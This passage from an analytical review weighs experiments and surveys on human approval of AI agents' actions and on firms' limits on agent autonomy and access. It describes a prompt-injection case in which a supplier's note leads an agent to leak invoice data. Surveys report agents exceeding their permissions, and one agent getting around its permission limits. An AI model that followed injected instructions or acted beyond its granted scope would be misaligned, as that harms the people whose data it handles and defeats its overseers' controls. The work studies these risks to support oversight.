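A player who lost the race also escaped the consequences of Unsafe moves. A company whose agent pays a fraudulent invoice loses the money whether or not it leads its market, which should make it more careful than the players were. But the players' setbacks hurt nobody else, while a company can pass some of the harm to its suppliers and customers. Companies also answer to managers, lawyers and customers, and have more than £2 at stake. The experiment is better evidence about how individuals react to a visible rival than about how often firms loosen their limits.

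Earlier research gives stronger reason than this one result to think that falling behind affects risk-taking. In the contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, including a 2010 study of risk-taking tournaments by Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka, people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took nearly everything. Other work, such as a 2012 study of tournaments by Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero, suggests that the effect depends on a contestant's current rank and on the rules. If the pattern carries over to companies, those losing customers would be the first to drop checks on their agents, while a market leader could keep them. Researchers could look for that difference among real firms.

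### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether people who approve an agent's actions notice when one is dangerous. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In its auto mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as risky.

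Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so by these figures, having a person review whatever the automated check allows would catch few of the commands it misses.

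People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after answering many similar requests. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so the results cannot show that the earlier prompts caused the decline.

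Fatigue cannot be the main explanation, because about 83 per cent of the commands got through even early on. The artificial setting probably explains some of this. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nobody would let a study do real damage. But in other ways the task should have been easier than it is at work, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work may look routine. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

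The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete. A check that blocked every command would score 100 per cent, so a fair test needs to count the harmless commands that each side blocked too. Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't include that count.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for having the product, and *Running auto mode in production* promotes it by reporting that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. The vendor's role gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose what to publish. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous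 commands still got past it, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely defeated prompt injection.

### Independent tests of human approval

In independent experiments, people also approved many bad requests, though fewer than Anthropic's testers did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a conventional approval prompt shows the reviewer nothing suspicious.

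Volunteers who saw conventional prompts approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Each made only 12 decisions after two for practice, so they had little time to grow tired. Missing information seems to have mattered more. Volunteers who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent. Those whose display combined the same facts into one statement of what the action would do approved 24 per cent. With only 20 volunteers per display, the drop from 32.5 to 24 per cent could be chance.

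With the best display, the median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with a conventional prompt, and volunteers rejected slightly more legitimate requests. Half of all the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept people alert. In an accounts department, where almost every request is harmless, people might catch a smaller share of the unsafe ones.

Showing people fewer approval prompts does not necessarily help them stop unwanted actions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had requested. People who were prompted about every action let through about 40 per cent of these excess actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never"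 for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They then saw only about 11 prompts, yet let through about 60 per cent of the excess actions. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why the second group did worse.

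In a third group, an automated reviewer let through about 46 per cent of the excess actions, no better than the people who had to approve each action. Anthropic's 89 per cent therefore describes one product facing obviously dangerous commands, and other automated checks may do much worse. Hossain and colleagues had more success with a system that tracked where the data in each file came from. When it blocked suspicious actions by one small AI model, successful attacks fell from 52 in 120 to 6, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The system relied on a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions, which a company may not have.

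People can also check an agent's work, miss the error and feel sure of the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The programmers missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. This fits what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias, a tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves.

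An obvious failure by the agent made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after such a failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that caution fades after a single good result.

Records of real code reviews suggest that scrutiny also declines over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 30 per cent of submissions in the first half of the period and 37 per cent in the second half. Between their first and last reviews, the number of comments they wrote per submission fell by about a fifth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months,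 so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, approving more of it with fewer comments would have been reasonable. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour that fits habituation, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments.

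### Approval on paper

The experiments are stronger evidence that human approval often fails than that fatigue causes the failures. People approved bad requests early in a session, after only a few prompts, and when they had too little information to judge. A company that only cuts the number of prompts may therefore gain little.

When human approvers catch few errors, a company also has a reason to drop checks even without competitors. In the invoice example, if the clerk caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, each check would cost £2 and save the company about 14p, not counting the harm from errors that spread. The company might still keep its approval prompts, because they satisfy auditors and give it someone to blame.

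A company that keeps the approval prompts can truthfully say that a person approves every payment, and its logs will confirm this. But the company still won't know how many bad payments that person would stop. To find out, it could use Anthropic's method on its own staff, occasionally inserting a fake request that would do no harm if approved and counting how many people refuse it.

Careful code review is also a poor predictor of careful review of an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, which was not significantly different. An agent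 can expose a password while writing faultless code, so a firm's strict code review would not catch the problem.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of approval prompts that a session can produce. In 31 reports, the prompt had not made clear what the action would do.

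Pressure to finish work quickly may connect these failures to competition. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee, describing work due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything". The study does not show that competition weakens approval, because deadlines can exist without rivals and participants were reporting their own behaviour. But it suggests how this could happen. A company might promise faster delivery to keep a customer, and its staff might then stop reading what they approve, even though the approval rules had not changed.

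## Surveys of what organisations say they allow

Surveys cover far more firms than any experiment on human approval, but they mostly record a firm's rules, not whether its staff read what they approve. Many recent surveys also come from companies that sell AI agents or protection against them. The results differ so widely that citing only one could make firms look very careful or very careless.

### What firms let their agents do

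In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes research and training on computer security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about how their organisations run agents, including a practice close to the rule in the security agencies' guidance (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Fifty-three per cent said their organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review higher-risk actions. Another 24 per cent said theirs keep a human in the loop for most tasks, and 13 per cent said theirs run agents fully autonomously.

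Under the most common arrangement, the invoice company's agent would sort bills alone and refer payments to a clerk for review. This fits the staged reading of the agencies' advice, provided the company expanded the agent's work step by step. On the strict reading, the 53 per cent with this arrangement do not follow the advice, because an agent whose higher-risk actions need review is already doing higher-risk work. It is hard to tell whether the 13 per cent follow the advice on either reading, because the Alliance's categories describe how much autonomy agents have, not what work they do. A firm whose only agent sorts invoices could give it full autonomy and still keep to low-risk tasks.

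The Alliance did this survey about four months before the agencies published their joint guidance, so these firms had reached a similar rule without it. They were less strict about agents that exceed their scope. In that case 38 per cent require human approval, 24 per cent require a log entry, and only 11 per cent block the action automatically. People often approved harmful requests in the experiments, so an approval prompt is a much weaker limit than a block.

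Some large companies report tighter limits. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesale firm, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No firm fully allowed agents to act on their own. The wholesalers still used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked, and they were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as a goal for the next five years.

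Judging by the percentages, PYMNTS probably asked about 20 firms in each trade. If so, the 5 per cent of retailers that let an agent act with human approval were a single company. Even if all 20 wholesalers gave the same answer, about one in seven wholesalers in the wider market could still do something else. PYMNTS also sometimes describes the access that firms allow and sometimes the access they "would grant", so some answers may describe agents that a firm does not yet have. An agent that only looks things up can still read suppliers' bank details, and the strict reading rules out that access.

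A much larger survey points the other way. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope supported, asked 1,253 security and IT professionals, "Which internal systems do your AI tools/agents have write access to?" Only 29 per cent said they allow none. Fifty-three per cent let AI change files in productivity and collaboration tools, 40 per cent let it write to email, and 27 per cent let it write to customer data platforms. In 8 per cent of organisations, AI can write to the system that controls access to all the others, so an agent could create accounts or raise its own privileges.

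The phrase "AI tools/agents" probably explains much of the difference from PYMNTS. Only a third of the same respondents said their organisation officially used agentic AI in production, so many of the tools with write access may be assistants that draft an email or edit a document when an employee asks.

Two surveys backed by companies that would profit from wider use of agents also found caution. Fortune (2025) reported that Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025 for the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services. Only 6 per cent fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, and 43 per cent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. In a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research, almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based work, and only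 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data (Business Standard, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026). Simple work is not always low-risk, though. An agent that pays any bill matching a purchase order follows a simple rule, but a wrong payment may be hard to recover.

The newest large survey, reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), shows the least caution. The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue about five categories of AI. In each category, more than half said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval.

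Vanson Bourne combined two very different arrangements, so this does not necessarily contradict the Alliance's 13 per cent. One of these, software that acts within set rules without routine review, might match the Alliance's most common answer, in which agents do low-risk work alone. The five categories also include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which is older software that follows fixed rules and whose every step few people would expect a clerk to approve. The highest figure, 59 per cent for conversational AI and virtual agents, is probably the most relevant to AI agents, but that category includes ordinary chatbots.

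### A fall in the summer of 2026

Most of these surveys were run only once, so they can't show whether firms are loosening their limits. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked in several months of 2026 whether firms let agents change live software and systems (production changes) on the strength of automated tests, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56 per cent of respondents at firms with autonomous agents allowed this or were building towards it within a year, compared with 75 per cent in July.

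VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, of whom about 118 worked at firms with agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the July total as 108. If both groups were random samples, chance alone would produce a 19-point gap between the months well under one time in a hundred. The 95 per cent range for the fall is roughly 6 to 32 points.

But each month's respondents were a different group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, not a random sample. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44 per cent of respondents in July and 53 per cent in August. This change can't explain the fall, because they were more permissive than average in both months, so a larger share of them should have raised the August figure. Among them, the figure fell from 88 to 61 per cent. The July and August groups could still have differed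 in ways that VentureBeat did not measure, such as their experience with agents.

The June result makes the trend harder to read. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that 66 per cent of 157 respondents that month allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If that figure covers only firms with agents, the fall from June to August is 10 percentage points, which could well be due to chance, and July may have been unusually high. If it covers every respondent, the matching figure for August is 47 per cent, and the fall from June is too large to be due to chance.

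The August figure also combines current practice with plans. Of the respondents at firms with agents, 32 per cent already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24 per cent were building towards allowing them. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 per cent in July to 42 per cent in August. Much of the change between the two months may therefore have been in plans, which a firm can drop without restricting any agent it already runs.

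VentureBeat's data does not show why respondents became more cautious. Bad experiences may be one reason. In August, 61 per cent of those whose firms test agents before release said that an AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. Yet in the July results, as Renascence reports them, firms that had suffered such a failure were moving faster than others towards removing people from these decisions. The failures need not have made these firms bolder, since a firm that runs many agents with little review will have both more failures and more ambitious plans. The July results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the view that the consequences of errors will keep firms careful.

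Cybersecurity Insiders asked more directly what firms did after a bad experience. In its survey, 39 per cent of respondents had suffered a near miss in which AI exposed or leaked sensitive data. Of all respondents, 22 per cent had suffered a near miss and then made significant changes, while 17 per cent, more than two in five of those affected, had not yet changed their approach.

### Whether the limits hold

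Agents can exceed the limits a firm sets. In September and November 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 445 IT and security professionals on behalf of Zenity, which sells security software for agents. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 per cent of organisations and that 8 per cent of respondents said this never happened. The summary page for the Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) says the 53 per cent had seen it "occasionally or sometimes". The remaining 39 per cent gave other answers. Zenity's chief executive nevertheless called scope violations routine at nine in ten organisations, a figure that includes everyone who did not answer "never".

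Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, found a higher rate in a survey for Cequence Security, which also sells protection for agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the answers of 202 technology and security leaders. TechInformed divides the 65 per cent into 29 per cent of organisations where an agent's out-of-scope action had a measurable impact and 36 per cent where someone caught it before it did material harm. Just over a third of respondents knew of no such action.

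The difference between 53 and 65 per cent does not show that violations became more common over the year. EMA included near misses and asked only organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Large firms are likely to run more agents, and surveys of this kind count firms, not actions. Suppose each agent has a 2 per cent chance of leaving its scope in a year. A firm with five agents then has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one violation, while a firm with 50 has a 64 per cent chance. The larger firm could have the same controls as the smaller one, or slightly better ones.

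Some firms also can't easily track what their agents do. In EMA's survey, 46 per cent could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. Seven organisations said they usually first heard about out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. So the third of respondents who knew of no violation may include some whose agents had committed one.

Respondents were much more confident about permissions than their own practice justified. In the same survey, 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 per cent applied least privilege when they set agents up, so at least 61 per cent of respondents were confident without applying it. Only 34.2 per cent checked whether an agent had authority for an action at the moment it acted. The rest relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews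 or inherited access.

These answers don't always contradict each other. The invoice company might let its agent read purchase orders all day, although the agent needs them for only an hour. A finance director could reasonably call this access appropriate, while a security specialist would say it violates least privilege. Being "at least somewhat confident" is also a weak claim, but Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the 94 per cent simply as confident. Alger (2026) changed the other figure, writing that a third of AI agents have least-privileged access. EMA had counted organisations, and a third of organisations could own far more or far fewer than a third of the agents.

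Still, surveys with different sponsors and questions found similar gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 57 per cent had moderate or high confidence in how they scoped agents' access, yet 74 per cent said that agents often received more access than necessary. It also reports that 31 per cent of organisations let agents work under a human user's identity, which means that an invoice agent logged in as the finance director can do anything the director can, even if written policy forbids it.

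The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of the 418 professionals surveyed were highly confident that they could see all their agents, although 82 per cent had in the past year discovered agents they did not know about. Finding an unknown agent might be a sign of good monitoring, but half of those organisations had found them more than once. Sixty-six per cent had clear guardrails for agents and 68 per cent reviewed agents' permissions, but monitoring was mostly periodic. A quarterly review can find that an agent has gained too much access, but it can't stop the agent from using that access before the review.

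Least privilege and effective limits matter on either reading of the agencies' advice. A firm that moves its agents to riskier work in stages needs these controls at least as much as one that keeps them to low-risk tasks, because its agents can do more damage. The evidence that firms neglect these controls is therefore more troubling than the evidence that they let agents do some work alone.

### Pressure to deploy

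Several surveys asked whether people felt pushed to accept more risk from AI than they wanted. *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), from the security company TrendAI, makes the most direct claim about competition. TrendAI had a pollster survey 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries, and 67 per cent said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand.

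TrendAI's announcement doesn't include the wording of the survey question. *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) comes closest, reporting that 66 per cent of Australian business decision-makers had felt pressure to approve AI initiatives that "posed potential security or compliance risks". Almost any AI project poses a potential risk, so a manager could say yes after a single email pressing for approval of a chatbot. The question also covers all AI, not only agents, and is about pressure that people felt, which some may have resisted.

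The figure for extreme concerns comes closer to describing what firms did, but it combines competition with internal demand. A sales team that wants a convenient tool creates internal demand even if the company has no rivals. It is also unclear whether the one in seven is a share of all respondents or only of those who felt pressure, which would be about one in ten overall. A second version of the announcement, TrendAI's *Organisations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), repeats the 67 per cent but gives different figures for other answers. For example, the share with only moderate confidence in their understanding of AI law is 64 per cent in one version and 55 per cent in the other.

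Business decision-makers feel the pressure as well as security staff. BusinessWorld's *PHL enterprises facing pressure to deploy AI despite risks, says study* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of business decision-makers in the Philippines had felt it, compared with 67 per cent of IT decision-makers. Executives may therefore be passing on pressure from boards, customers or investors, although the survey answers do not show where it began.

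Delinea's *Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race* (2026) looks at limits on access. Delinea, which sells access-control software, had the pollster Censuswide survey 2,001 IT decision-makers at organisations already using or testing AI. Ninety per cent reported that security teams faced pressure to loosen access controls to support AI-driven automation; about 20 per cent reported strong pressure and the other 70 per cent weaker pressure. The headline of Ordman (2026), *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity*, omits this breakdown.

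Delinea also asked what happens when security requirements conflict with business speed. Fewer than a third of organisations consistently enforced the requirements. About a quarter granted exceptions case by case, and another quarter disabled controls temporarily or gave standing privileges. In about 11 per cent, people bypassed the controls by using AI without permission. These answers are better evidence that pressure weakens limits than respondents' reports of feeling pressure. They also match interviews in which software developers described approving requests carelessly under a deadline.

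Delinea's report discusses competition mostly in its commentary. A security consultant quoted in the report attributes the pressure to fear of falling behind competitors, but the published survey results do not separate that fear from other reasons for haste. When Delinea asked for the biggest barrier to reducing agents' standing access, 25 per cent named performance or reliability and 18 per cent named business expectations for speed. Others lacked an alternative or had unsuitable tools. Reliability would matter even to a company without competitors, since an invoice agent that loses its access at midnight and stops working would disrupt its business too.

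Other surveys link speed to competition in statements that are easy to agree with. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87 per cent said that AI initiatives needed faster authorization to stay competitive. Someone who just finds the approval process slow would probably agree, and a project can be approved faster without loosening any limit on the agent. Of those who wanted faster authorization, 91 per cent also wanted more effective control of AI. In Cybersecurity Insiders' survey, 34 per cent said the biggest barrier to secure AI was business pressure to adopt it faster than security could keep up, compared with 25 per cent who named a lack of skills. That pressure could have many sources besides competition.

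Security staff do not always give in to pressure. CIO Influence quotes the head of Apono, another company that sells access controls, as saying that security chiefs are "pressing the brakes" on agents. A Ponemon Institute survey, described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that concerns about managing risk were delaying deployment and that only 38 per cent of organisations had adopted agents fully or in part. SecurityBrief US describes executives and technical leaders promoting agents as a source of efficiency and advantage, while security teams remain accountable for the risk. Reports of pressure and reports of resistance could therefore both be accurate, even about the same company.

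Together, these surveys support the claim that people feel pressure to move quickly and that some firms weaken their controls as a result. They provide little evidence about how much of that pressure comes from rivals. None of the published results show how many respondents had removed a particular limit on an agent mainly because a competitor had done so, or compare firms with many competitors to firms with few.

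Stated priorities are also hard to interpret, because managers know which answer sounds responsible. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45 per cent ranked strong governance and access controls among their highest priorities, and only 26 per cent named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Cybersecurity Insiders found that 52 per cent thought regulation forces change in AI security and 47 per cent thought a breach does, which suggests that good intentions alone often aren't enough.

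### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from who answers. In VentureBeat's survey, executives who buy AI were more willing than other respondents to do without human review. Security chiefs may be more doubtful. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security chiefs and executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. EMA's 94 per cent counted people who were only somewhat confident, and its sample included chief information officers and IT directors as well as security chiefs.

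The definition of an agent matters as much. The Alliance asked about agents, Cybersecurity Insiders about "AI tools/agents", and Vanson Bourne about categories that include old-fashioned automation. Surveys also count different things. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring IT systems, reports that a human verifies 69 per cent of agents' decisions, while the Alliance's survey found that 77 per cent of organisations keep some human review. These figures are not comparable, because a firm that reviews one decision in a thousand could still be counted in the 77 per cent.

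Companies' plans suggest more autonomy than their agents have now. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of leaders expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, found that all 500 senior executives it surveyed planned to expand their use of agents in 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Neither figure shows that firms are accepting more risk, because the first is a forecast and a company can expand its use by giving the same low-risk job to more agents.

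Even surveys by the same organisation can give very different results a few months apart. In the Alliance's survey for Zenity in late 2025, 47 per cent of organisations had suffered a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In its survey for Token Security in January 2026, 65 per cent had suffered an agent-related incident. Chance alone would almost never produce an 18-point gap between samples of this size. Incidents may have become more common, but a small difference in what counted as an incident, or in where the Alliance found its respondents, could also explain the gap.

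The sponsor usually has a say in the questions. Zenity, Token Security and Aembit each paid for a survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analysed the data themselves. Each survey found serious gaps in the area that its sponsor's product covers. Zenity's product controls what agents do while running, and its survey found agents exceeding their permissions. Token Security manages agents' identities from creation to retirement, and its survey found that only 21 per cent of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. In February, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84 per cent of organisations in its survey for Strata Identity doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access.

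Sponsorship by companies that sell agent security doesn't make the answers false, and those companies may have started because they saw these gaps. But a sponsor can choose which problems to ask about, word the answer options so that a minor problem counts, and put the worst number in the headline. For example, Cybersecurity Insiders states that 91 per cent of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. Its chart shows that 24 per cent of respondents could prevent some actions in advance, which leaves 67 per cent who see them only in the logs or not at all.

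Results that go against a sponsor's interest deserve somewhat more weight. Workato and Amazon Web Services would presumably have preferred to find that companies trust agents with core processes, and Token Security had little to gain from finding that two thirds of organisations have clear guardrails. Some caution is still sensible, because a company that sells automation can present low trust as a problem that its product solves.

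### The figures against the two readings

The table gives the main figures with their sources. Unless the question appears in quotation marks, the wording is a summary.

| Survey | Sample | Sponsor | Question and main answers | Strict reading | Staged reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 (Fortune) | 603 business and technology leaders | Workato and Amazon Web Services | How far do you trust agents? 43% only with limited or routine tasks, 6% fully with core processes | Attitudes fit the advice, practice unknown | Same |
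| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity | Do agents exceed their permissions? 53% occasionally or sometimes, 8% never | Even a low-risk limit may not hold | A reason to delay wider scope |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | How do agents operate? 53% alone on low-risk tasks with review above that, 24% with a human in the loop for most tasks, 13% fully autonomous | At least 53% in breach | Up to 77% could comply |
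| Cybersecurity Insiders, early 2026 | 1,253 security and IT professionals | Netskope | "Which internal systems do your AI tools/agents have write access to?" 29% none, 53% productivity tools, 8% identity systems | The 8% are almost certainly in breach, others depend on the task | Depends on approval rules |
| TrendAI, published March 2026 | 3,700 business and IT decision-makers | TrendAI | Have you felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns? 67% yes | Shows pressure, not a breach | Same |
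| Delinea, published March 2026 | 2,001 IT decision-makers at firms using or testing AI | Delinea | What happens when security conflicts with speed? Fewer than a third consistently enforce security | Suggests weak limits | Suggests that scope widens without enough evidence |
| PYMNTS, May 2026 | 60 technology executives at large US firms | None named | What access do agents get? Look-up only at 100% of wholesalers, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms | Most comply, if the data is not sensitive | Most comply |
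| VentureBeat, August 2026 (Plumb) | 140 readers and panel members, about 118 at firms with agents | VentureBeat | Can agents make production changes without human review? 32% already for low-risk cases, 24% building towards it | Depends on whether a production change can be low-risk | The 32% could comply if their tests are good enough |
| EMA, published August 2026 (Mascellino) | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security | Have agents acted out of scope? 65% yes. Do you apply least privilege? 32.7% yes | About two thirds fall short on permissions | Same |
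| Vanson Bourne, published November 2026 (Pogorelec) | 3,600 business decision-makers | None named | Can your AI act without routine review or human approval? More than half yes in each of five categories | Unclear, because the risk of the tasks is unknown | Same |

On the strict reading, most firms in the Alliance's January survey don't follow the advice, while most of the large firms in PYMNTS's survey may follow it. On the staged reading, most firms in both surveys could be following the advice on autonomy. Firms look worse on permissions. The two readings don't differ there, and EMA's, Delinea's and Aembit's results all suggest that many organisations grant agents more access than they should.

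A survey could also ask whether a firm had evidence from tests before it widened an agent's permissions, but a manager might not remember which came first. Following the same firms over time would be more reliable. VentureBeat came closest by repeating its question each month, but it asked different people each time, so its results do not show that any firm changed its limits.

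## Studies of the teams that build and run agents

The engineers who built a company's agents usually know what those agents can access, while a manager who answers a survey may not. Studies of these engineers cover fewer organisations than most of the surveys, but they give more detail about where a team has set limits and why.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, all of which had real users, and on 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025. Only 111 survey respondents said how far along their system was, and the researchers kept the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot.

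The researchers found interviewees through their professional networks and at technical events, starting with large technology companies. They advertised the survey at a summit and a meetup on agents, in an online course and on social media. A team that ran its agents carelessly would have had little reason to describe them to researchers, and some companies' policies prohibited taking part. The sample also leaves out agents that firms tried and abandoned. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as "fixed prevalence estimates".

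Respondents could skip any question, so most results cover far fewer than 86 systems.

| Question | Systems with an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | 60 | 68% at most 10, 47% fewer than 5 |
| Who mainly uses it? | 67 | 52% employees, 40% outside customers, 8% other software |
| In which fields? (several allowed) | 69 | 48% technology, 44% finance and banking, 42% corporate services |
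| How does the team check its output? (several allowed) | 31 | 74% people, 52% another AI model, 42% fixed rules |
| What data does it handle? (several allowed) | 27 to 29 | 69% retrieve confidential or sensitive data |
| What is the biggest challenge? | 29 | 38% technical performance, 17% compliance and user trust, 3% transparency and governance |

Even in a random sample of 29 systems, a result of 69 per cent would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

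### Short runs and narrow access

Nearly half of the systems stopped for a person within about four steps. An invoice agent could open an attachment, find the purchase order, compare the two and write a draft entry in that many steps. But its fifth step could be a payment, so the number of steps measures an agent's autonomy but is a poor measure of the harm it could do. A short run also doesn't always reflect caution. Simple tasks end after a few steps, and some teams capped the number of steps to keep responses fast.

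The interviews are more informative about deliberate limits. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow the team had laid out in advance. In one insurance case, for example, the agent always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. It chose how to do each step but could not change the order or add a goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updated old code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and its changes had to pass automated checks before they reached the real code.

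Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which engineers then carry out. Three teams used sandboxes, and one put a layer of software between the agent and the live systems. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings. At least nine of the 20 teams reported none of these four restrictions, and may have relied on fixed workflows or human approval.

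Some teams checked only some of the outputs. The insurance team had a second AI model score its confidence in each output, and experts reviewed the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the others. This resembles the partial review that can be cheapest for a firm in the economic model, although it depends on the second model giving low scores to doubtful outputs.

Pan and colleagues found that agents ran for more steps before a person intervened when the sample included prototypes and research systems. They interpret this as teams tightening control as systems approach release. But the study compared different systems and did not follow any over time, so the finding could also mean that agents built for long runs are rarely released.

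### Confidential data and the two readings

About 20 of the 29 systems (69 per cent) retrieve confidential or sensitive data, so they fail the strict reading of the security agencies' advice, however closely people supervise them. The insurance team protected its medical records with a contract that bars the AI provider from training on them, but the contract would not prevent the agent from putting one patient's details in another's file.

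The large share of systems in finance and banking is weaker evidence of risky use, because a bank's agent might only answer employees' questions about holiday leave. Several of the paper's authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, which may also have brought more banks into the sample.

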